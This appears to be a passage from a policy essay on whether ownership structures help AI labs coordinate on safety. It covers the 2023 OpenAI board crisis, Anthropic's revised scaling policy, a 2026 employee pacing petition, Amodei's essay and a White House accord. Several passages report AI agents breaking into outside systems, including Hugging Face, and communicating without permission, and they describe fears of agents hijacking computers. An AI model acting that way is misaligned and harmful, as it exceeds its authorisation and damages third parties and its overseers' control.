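Microsoft could defeat the board without votes because it had a license to OpenAI's technology and could offer jobs to the people who knew how to develop it further. The employees also had money at stake, since Altman's dismissal endangered a share sale, led by Thrive, that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Their letter does not show how much they cared about the sale and how much about Altman. Either way, people with a financial interest in OpenAI but no control rights overruled directors who had full control and apparently little or no equity.

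A rival should have concluded that OpenAI's board could not carry out a decision that nearly all the staff rejected. That is a serious weakness in a partner to a safety agreement, though the crisis was an unusually hard test because the directors explained very little and removed a popular leader instead of delaying a particular model. A board that published a failed safety test might keep more of its staff.

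OpenAI's board would also have been stronger if Microsoft had belonged to an agreement covering the disputed work. Employees could still have moved there, but they could not have resumed that work. A joint commitment can therefore protect each lab's board from the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's, if it includes the companies most likely to hire that lab's staff.

During the crisis, the directors also approached Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a deal that could have merged the two labs. He refused to negotiate, although the labs had a shared history and similar concerns about safety.

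### Was the dismissal about safety?

Fried and Reiter think the directors dismissed Altman at least partly because they believed he was commercializing products too quickly and telling them too little. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic. According to an internal memo, the directors did not dismiss him for malfeasance, but Shear denied that they had done so over disagreements.

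In May 2024 Toner gave a fuller explanation, saying that Altman had failed to tell the board about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale had concluded in March, after an investigation, that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal", but OpenAI released no written report. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of material for the board, alleging that Altman had misled directors and managers, particularly about safety.

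If Toner is right, the dispute was mainly about honesty, which matters more for coordination than a quarrel over a release date. If a board cannot find out what its company is doing, it cannot assure a rival that the company is keeping an agreement. Outside inspectors would help because they would not have to rely on the chief executive's account.

### The Harvard critique of mission guardians

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who can override investors and answer only to themselves. They know of only three companies that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors whose interests sharply conflicted with the mission: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics such as Weiss mostly worry that guardians will give in to commercial pressure and do too little. Fried and Reiter argue, based on the crisis, that guardians can also do too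 much, harming both the investors and their own mission.

The paper's main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream in Israel indefinitely. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes in the paper.

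Fried and Reiter see a similar result at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, but Altman kept his job, and researchers with a reputation for caution, including Sutskever, later left to start competing companies. OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. Fried and Reiter doubt that either crisis would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

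*Social Mission Impossible* (2024), an article in the Washington University Law Review, blames the parent company in the Ben & Jerry's dispute. It argues that a subsidiary with a social mission is vulnerable to a parent that has different motives and no checks on its power, and that investors who wanted both profit and activism also lose out.

The later history of Ben & Jerry's suggests that its independent directors had too little protection rather than too much power. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025, and the new parent imposed a retroactive term limit that made the chair and two other independent directors ineligible. The rest resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

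OpenAI's directors had stronger legal protection and still lost, so their defeat supports Weiss's criticism as well as Fried and Reiter's. Two failures are also too few to show that guardians usually harm their mission. But defenders of mission control cannot count on support from all of OpenAI's former guardians. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies must not govern themselves.

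Fried and Reiter accept that guardians at AI labs might benefit society, because governments have limited ability to regulate such a fast-moving technology. But they doubt that guardians at one or two labs would achieve much, because other companies would rush to take the business those labs gave up. This is a good argument against relying on one lab's restraint, but a weaker one against guardians who use their position to bring competitors into a joint agreement.

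Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's failsafe, which let a supermajority of stockholders overrule its trust, may help explain why Anthropic has avoided a similar crisis. They call it a "kill switch" and concede that it makes the guardians more likely to do too little.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI might have established whether a donor could hold the lab to its original charitable purpose. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a business that enriched them.

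After three weeks of testimony in Oakland, California, a nine-person jury rejected Musk's claims on May 18, 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was advisory, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Musk sued in August 2024, so the verdict implies that the three years began no later than August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

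The court did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its mission. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust". He had compared the company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations were too unspecific to create such a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. They also stressed that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth about $200 billion. A rival would care more about whether the nonprofit can make the company stop work than about the size of its stake.

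Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). The appeal is unlikely to settle the larger question. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* predicts that the court will consider only a narrow legal point, such as when a reasonable person should have realized that OpenAI had changed.

Musk already owned a competing lab when he sued, so this case is the closest example of a rival trying to enforce another lab's mission in court. But he based his claims on his donations, and most rivals have never given OpenAI money. A legal deadline decided the case, and OpenAI's ownership played no visible part. The outcome therefore gave rivals no reason to conclude anything about whether OpenAI was faithful to its mission, though it should have made them less confident that a private lawsuit could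 keep the company faithful.

The case also shows how hard it is to enforce a broad purpose when a company changes gradually. A safety contract between labs could avoid some of this difficulty by setting deadlines for each lab to prove it has complied. Missing a deadline would be a clear breach, and the time limit for suing would start on a known date.

### Anthropic drops its unilateral promise to pause

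Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied safeguards to what the company's models could do. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against theft and misuse. PC Gamer quotes the original promise, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic did not make it conditional on what its rivals did.

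Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

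| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that case | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
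| A competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several labs are close together and at least one is careless | No specific promise to delay |

People who fear a race worry most about the last situation. In the two-lab game described earlier, Anthropic has moved from promising to be Careful whatever its rival does to promising to be Careful if it can trust its rival. The new position can still support cooperation, but one careless lab is enough to release Anthropic from its promise, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence.

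Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests could not clearly show when a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick biology tests, but the risk remained uncertain even after a long laboratory study. Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate favored competitiveness. Some future safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report's assessment that the highest level of security against foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible".

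Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful lab could make the world less safe, because the labs with the weakest protections would then set the pace. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023. The company also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet happened and that its existing safeguards had been manageable. It therefore gave up the promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it when doing so required a major sacrifice.

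The policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a limited role in changing it. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees cannot veto a change, although in the same month they gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Later revisions gave them more information but no power to stop work. In April 2026, Anthropic let the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company also clarified that month that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

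According to Semafor, one board member defended the new policy as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Critics valued the old policy because it kept the lab from changing course when tempted, and a rival wants the same assurance. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any lab's safety promises worthless. In a second post, he objected that the policy required no check before a release. He also wanted Anthropic to commit to maintaining the practical ability to pause.

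Other critics had never trusted the old policy. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. She thought the company had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on current harms such as chatbot errors.

The broadest protest came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it is dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organizers' three main charges were the February change, the company's pursuit of self-improving AI, and its lobbying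 on safety bills.

The signers include Oliver Hart, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts and control rights; Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company; and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go faster. The list therefore shows wide distrust of Anthropic, but not agreement that it should have kept its promise to pause. Their charge that Anthropic had "quietly weakened" its pledges is also unfair as a description of the February change, which the company announced and explained at length.

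*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24. Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in its public offering, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If damage to a lab's reputation is supposed to punish it for weakening its promises, the damage was too small or came too late to prevent a record share sale.

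In February, a rival should have concluded that Anthropic could withdraw any promise that nobody outside the company could enforce. It should also have taken Anthropic's new conditions seriously as an opening offer, because those conditions describe what other labs would have to do to obtain a delay. An agreement would need to replace Anthropic's judgment of what counts as "strong evidence" with tests that every lab accepted.

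Competition explains the change better than ownership does. Amazon and Google had no votes they could use to demand it, and Semafor reports that the head of Google DeepMind, a lab with a very different owner, shared Anthropic's doubts about slowing down alone. Anthropic's need for capital may have added to the pressure, since its public offering was nine months away, but there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change. The trustees may also have agreed with the change because they thought staying in the race served Anthropic's mission better, in which case investors did not override the mission.

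### OpenAI postpones its stock market listing

On September 11, 2026, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" to do so given concerns about AI safety (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). AI agents had recently broken into websites and communicated with each other without permission, and Altman said OpenAI needed time to work out what safety would require of companies and governments. He also defended the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, saying the company had to be able to make decisions that were "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

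OpenAI had commercial reasons to delay its listing, and these were public months before Altman gave the safety reason. In June, Quartz (2026) relayed a New York Times report that advisers had given Altman a choice between listing in 2027 at $1 trillion and listing sooner for less. He refused to accept less than $1 trillion, 37% above the $730 billion valuation in OpenAI's latest private fundraising. SpaceX's shares had also performed poorly after its record offering, according to The Decoder. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 13% in a day on news of the likely delay.

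The safety explanation was not entirely new. Altman had earlier told employees that progress in self-improving AI might change the world in surprising ways and make it better to remain private for a time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* was skeptical, noting that OpenAI was still burning cash and that Anthropic was growing faster.

The delay may still have been costly. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* thought OpenAI had more to lose from waiting than other companies because it needed public investors' money. The investments that Amazon and Nvidia announced in February could reduce that need.

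Rivals should have treated OpenAI's decision to postpone its share sale as weak evidence that it would slow down. Postponing a share sale does not delay a training run, and a company under any kind of ownership can postpone one. The delay may make a later safety agreement somewhat easier to keep, because OpenAI will not have to explain lost revenue to public investors every quarter. But its employees must also wait longer to sell their shares on a public market, and they may resist anything that postpones the listing again.

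Mission control does not explain the choice either. Anthropic, the other mission-controlled lab, went ahead with its own offering ten weeks later, although Amodei had called for slower AI development in September. The two companies' market prospects are a simpler explanation for the difference. Altman would have sent rivals a much stronger signal if he had turned down investors who were offering the full $1 trillion.

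## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development together

Most of the evidence so far concerns labs that acted separately. The closest thing to a direct test of whether ownership affects coordination came in the summer and autumn of 2026, when the leaders of several labs publicly discussed slowing down together. They agreed more than expected but promised little, and the accord that most of them later signed does not limit the speed of AI development.

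### The employee petition

In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm for AI's effects on society, argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. According to Philstar (2026), the institute reasoned that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good, but that if one company stopped alone, its rivals would pull ahead. It said a real pause would need several companies, in both the United States and China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify. This position was consistent with the conditional policy Anthropic had adopted in February.

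On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They wanted Washington to back work with other countries on tools for controlling the speed of automated AI research. They did not ask their employers to slow down, and their signatures did not commit the companies to anything.

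Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the petition, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) lists several others.

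| Employer | Signers on July 28 | Share of signers | Share of the employer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No estimate |

The numbers of signers come from a copy of the public list saved on the day of publication by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask calculated the shares of staff from slightly later counts and LinkedIn's figures for each company's workforce, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. These shares are rough, particularly for Google, where some signers work outside Google DeepMind.

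Employees of the two mission-controlled labs made up 76% of the signers. Ownership does not obviously explain this, because Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, while OpenAI's were less than twice as likely to sign as Google's. People who worry about AI are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and its employees could see that their chief executive had signed.

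Staff opinion at one lab matters to its rivals because OpenAI's employees showed in November 2023 that they could reverse a board's decision by threatening to leave. If most of a lab's staff wanted a slowdown, its board could agree to one with less fear of a revolt. The petition does not show majority support. Fewer than 10% of staff had signed at each of the three labs for which Trask had figures, and those who signed had not been asked to accept a lower share price.

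Mowshowitz called SpaceX the one conspicuous absence. Two days later, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) listed xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signers' employers. Both accounts may be right, since the list had grown to 1,273 names by then. The signers disagreed about what to do next. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller American lab Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

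### Amodei's essay

During a security test in July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. Anthropic found less serious incidents in its own tests. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated, although both were reportedly also working on more powerful models. These pauses were the closest either lab came to slowing down, but each lab was investigating its own models, and there is no sign that either made its pause conditional on the other's.

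On September 12, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about AI, Amodei proposed a broader plan. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. Second, the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

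Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense. He argued that models in 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, so a lab would not have known what to do with the extra time. Current models do show these problems, and he believed that another year or two of research before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

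His plan has three steps, which the labs and governments need not take strictly in order.

**Embedded evaluators.** Each lab would give a team from an outside evaluator, such as METR, continuous access like an employee's. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the lab was following its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what other labs did, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other labs.

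**Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support.

**Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

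The first step matters most for trust between labs. Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that firms find it harder to sustain pacing when they can hide their progress, and an evaluator who sees training runs would make hiding harder. But a rival benefits only if it learns what the evaluator found. Amodei's plan would work better between labs if one organization sent teams to several labs and could tell them all whether each was keeping an agreement, without revealing product plans.

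Amodei pointed out that the second step is limited by American labs' lead over Chinese developers, who will pull ahead if the labs slow down by more than that lead. If the lead is eight months, coordination among democracies could provide at most eight months of the one or two years he wanted, and the rest would have to come from an agreement with China or from a longer lead. A slowdown that suited every American owner might therefore still be too short.

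### Who agreed, and who promised anything

The other leaders replied within hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after Amodei published the essay. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that evening. Only one of the three replies contained a promise, although Berkowitz describes the exchange as the four biggest labs endorsing a slower pace.

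| Leader or company | Response to the essay | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote it | To admit embedded evaluators, whatever others do |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" | To admit embedded evaluators; no date |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | None |
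| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | No reply in Berkowitz's account | None on pacing |
| Microsoft's leadership | No reply in Berkowitz's account | None on pacing |

Altman promised fairly clearly that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes a post in which he called this "a great idea" and added that "we will do the same". He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. But he did not name an evaluator, describe what its team would see, or explain what would happen if it reported a broken commitment.

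Hassabis could promise less than the others because Alphabet decides what Google DeepMind signs. As SpaceX's controlling founder, Musk could have admitted evaluators to its AI division the same day without asking anyone. He made no such commitment, and his silence on it is more informative than his approval of the essay.

By early December, no lab appeared to have announced that an embedded team had started work. Anthropic and OpenAI may have been negotiating contracts or admitted evaluators quietly. But other labs cannot rely on the evaluators to verify anything until the two companies name them and publish the terms of their access.

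The replies somewhat support the view that mission-controlled labs go first. If two of the six American labs had made this promise at random, the chance of those two being OpenAI and Anthropic would have been one in 15. But Anthropic had written the proposal, and OpenAI had the most to gain from reassuring people after its agents' attack. The promise also required fairly little of them. Outside evaluators may embarrass a lab or slow some of its work, but neither company agreed to delay training a model.

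### The White House accord

On September 29, seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) lists the signers as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign.

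*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg suggested the accord to President Trump at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. This fits poorly with the idea that mission-controlled labs write the rules and others follow, because the only text that all the main labs except Microsoft accepted that autumn came from Meta, a founder-controlled company that had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice a year earlier.

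The accord is less than 400 words long, as New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) points out. It has four layers:

- internal controls that track what models can do in areas such as biology, chemistry and hacking, and that stop them from breaking into other systems
- a dedicated team inside the company to manage those controls
- an external auditor to check that the controls work
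- an independent committee of the board to oversee the team, review the auditor's reports and make sure the company deals with the risks

Deutscher notes that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. The accord is weaker than Amodei's plan in two ways: auditors can check a company's controls without seeing training continuously, as an employee would, and there are no limits comparable to his on the rate of progress. Its signers declared that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint commitment. If Meta ignored the accord, Google would still be just as bound by it but would have no claim against Meta.

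The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves", though he notes a vague reference to future laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". On the same day, OpenAI unveiled products meant to make AI more independent in everyday life. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began attacking outside systems. If that report is right, an evaluator with an office at OpenAI might have heard warnings that an auditor who arrived later to test the controls might have missed.

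### The deadlines

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the government's AI task force. Trump had announced the task force in October and put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The companies agreed to form their internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027.

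The commitment on boards is softer, because each company only "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance (White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline by engaging an auditor on December 31 and receive its first report a year later.

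These deadlines still make the accord easier to check than most earlier pledges. Anyone can find out in January whether Meta has named an auditor. The deadlines do less to make the labs comparable, because each company sets its own minimum standards and none requires two companies to use the same auditor or tests. The signers are supposed to meet regularly to work out shared standards and best practices, so this could change.

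The FTC chairman's role on the task force may also reassure the companies, since his agency could investigate them for working together. But his role gives them no legal immunity, and consumers can sue without his permission, as some did in September over the alleged slowdown pact.

### What independent board oversight would mean at each lab

A board committee can be independent of the company's managers but not of the person who chooses the board. This would matter if, for example, an auditor reported a week before a launch that a model's safeguards against hacking did not work, and the chief executive wanted to launch anyway.

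OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could already stop the launch. But it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the accord calls for a committee of the company's own board. OpenAI could reasonably count the existing committee as meeting this requirement, since it has more power than the accord requires. If OpenAI formed a new committee from the company's directors, most of the members would probably sit on both boards. They might then review for the Foundation a launch they had already approved for the company.

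At Anthropic, the obvious committee members would be the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If all four of the trust's seats were full, these directors could respond to an auditor's warning with a board decision to delay, but they might not be able to if one seat were empty. The trustees could not sit on the committee because they are not directors.

Meta could easily form a committee that looks independent, because almost all its directors meet the stock exchange's definition of independence. The committee could question Zuckerberg, and the full board could in principle tell him to wait, but the directors would know that he could replace them. Their best remaining option would be to resign and publicly explain why, which would at least warn rivals and regulators. Alphabet's directors have a little more protection, because neither founder alone has enough votes to replace them.

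SpaceX is the hardest case. An independent safety committee would be a real change there, but Musk could still choose a majority of the board on which its members would serve. He is also the chief executive, so he could vote out the people reviewing his own launch.

A committee of the same size with the same written duties would therefore give a rival much more assurance at OpenAI or Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX. A founder could narrow the gap by promising not to remove committee members for a fixed term, or by giving the committee a contractual right to stop a release, as OpenAI's committee has. The accord requires neither step. A committee would also be more independent at a company under ordinary shareholder control, where no single person could dismiss it, but Microsoft, the only major American lab owner of that type, did not sign the accord.

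### Could the labs simply slow down?

On the night Amodei's essay appeared, David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, it would show that they wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect them from competitors, or were staging an "election-season psyop". Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up.

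Sacks's dare is a poor test of sincerity. In an assurance game, a lab moderately concerned about the public would fail it, and so would a lab seeking only profit, but the concerned lab would slow down under an agreement it trusted. Amodei had also said openly that the second step of his plan required the whole industry.

Sacks was right, however, that the labs could have done more alone. Either company could have named its evaluators, published the terms of their access, or stated its conditions for delaying a model precisely enough for rivals to meet them. These steps would have required little effort and no exemption.

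### Does the leader gain most from a slowdown?

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought it came second to his commercial ambitions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Anthropic was winning the race, that every part of the plan would benefit the company, and that it would revise the plan whenever the plan got in its way. He added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Anthropic has already withdrawn its earlier promise to pause, so the claim that it would revise the plan is hard to dismiss.

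A slowdown benefits the leading lab, as critics charge, if everyone slows equally and the ranking stays the same. But the leader loses if smaller or foreign developers keep going, and it may also give up the chance to extend its lead by using AI to build better AI. Rivals may still have reason to agree to a slowdown, since even the profit-seeking labs in the two-lab game earned more when both held back. Albergotti (2026) suggested in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. If racing is expensive for everyone, shareholder-owned labs also have a reason to want an agreement to slow down.

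Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is stronger. He argued that supervisors can work inside banks because the government puts them there and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a lab pays well depend on the lab, and if they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, many will eventually apply for the engineers' jobs. He compared the arrangement to Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop its client's fraud. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

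Amodei does want governments to require evaluators at other labs, so he and Karpf disagree less about legal requirements than Karpf suggests. But Anthropic made its commitment before any such law existed. Until there is one, the labs could reduce the problem by paying evaluators through a common fund, barring them from joining a lab for a year or two after they leave, and giving them the right to report publicly if a lab ends their access. The auditors hired under the White House accord will need similar protection, since each company chooses its own auditors.

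### Anthropic speeds up

On November 5, ABC News published an Associated Press story, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), which reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before. This looked like hypocrisy to critics because Amodei had written less than two months earlier that "we must slow the pace".

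Anthropic had not broken a promise, because it had committed to evaluators rather than to a slower pace, and most of the year in question came before the essay. Faster development was also one of Amodei's reasons for writing it. But the finding weakens the hope that a mission-controlled lab would slow down first and wait for others to follow. Whatever its trustees and directors thought of the essay, Anthropic acted as if it expected its rivals to keep racing.

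### Did the positions follow ownership?

Ownership fits the pattern of promises on embedded evaluators well, since only the two mission-controlled labs promised to admit them, and did so before any government asked. Ownership does not explain who approved of pacing, since Musk and Hassabis also did, or who signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which have no controlling owner, did not sign, but Nvidia, another ordinary listed company, did. Microsoft later signed the Paris Call in November, so it did not oppose voluntary pledges in general.

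Market position is of limited use as an explanation because it can account for almost any answer. A leader might support a slowdown to protect its lead, and a lab that is behind might support one to catch up. Musk also had a commercial reason to oppose a slowdown, since it could reduce what Anthropic pays SpaceX for computing power. He expressed approval despite that interest, but he promised nothing, so his approval did not require him to give up any income.

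The companies' relations with the government best explain why they ended the autumn with auditors and board committees instead of a slower pace. In mid-September, with midterm elections 51 days away, members of Congress were pressing to act on AI, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown. But the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China, and Trump had pushed back against calls to slow down. The companies could satisfy both Congress and the White House by accepting oversight that did not slow them down. Amodei signed even though he had asked for much more. The Commerce Department had already suspended one of his company's models, and he had become a favorite target of Trump's supporters.

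An owner's mission may still affect how far a lab goes beyond what officials ask. The January deadlines will give some early evidence. If ownership matters, OpenAI and Anthropic should give their auditors wider access than Meta and SpaceX do, and should let their board committees stop a release. If all four do only the minimum, the White House will have influenced their safety practices more than their owners did.

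## State stakes in AI companies

The White House obtained the labs' promises on auditors and board committees without owning shares in any of them, though it had considered becoming a shareholder earlier in 2026. A government that owned part of every leading lab might find it easier to get them to coordinate, but it would also lose money whenever a safety rule reduced their profits.

### The American proposals of 2026

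Sam Altman suggested to President Trump early in 2025 that the government take stakes in AI companies, according to Quartz (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would invest in AI companies and could pay the returns to households. The idea became a political issue on June 2, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Three days later, Trump told reporters that the American public could become "a partner with the companies" (SiliconANGLE, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, 2026). People involved had mentioned stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios (*Trump*, 2026).

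In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government 5% of its shares and that it hoped other labs would do the same. SiliconANGLE (2026) calculated that a 5% stake was then worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI and $48.25 billion at Anthropic. Tom's Hardware noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and reported that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

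Anthropic supports sharing AI's profits with the public but has not offered its own shares. Quartz reported in June that the company was not discussing equity with the administration. Anthropic has argued for investment accounts for all citizens, with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens. In a June essay, Amodei suggested that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders's bill quotes an Anthropic proposal for a sovereign wealth fund that would "shape the sector's behavior", which implies that the fund would have some influence over the sector as well as receive dividends.

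| Proposal | Size of stake | Votes and board seats | Access to information | Money for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's voluntary stakes | 1–5% discussed | No terms published | No terms published | Possibly dividends to households |
| OpenAI's idea | 5% of each leading lab | None reported | None reported | Shares or returns for households |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | Both | Through its directors | Payments and public services |
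| Anthropic's position | No offer of its own shares | None | None | Taxes and investment accounts |

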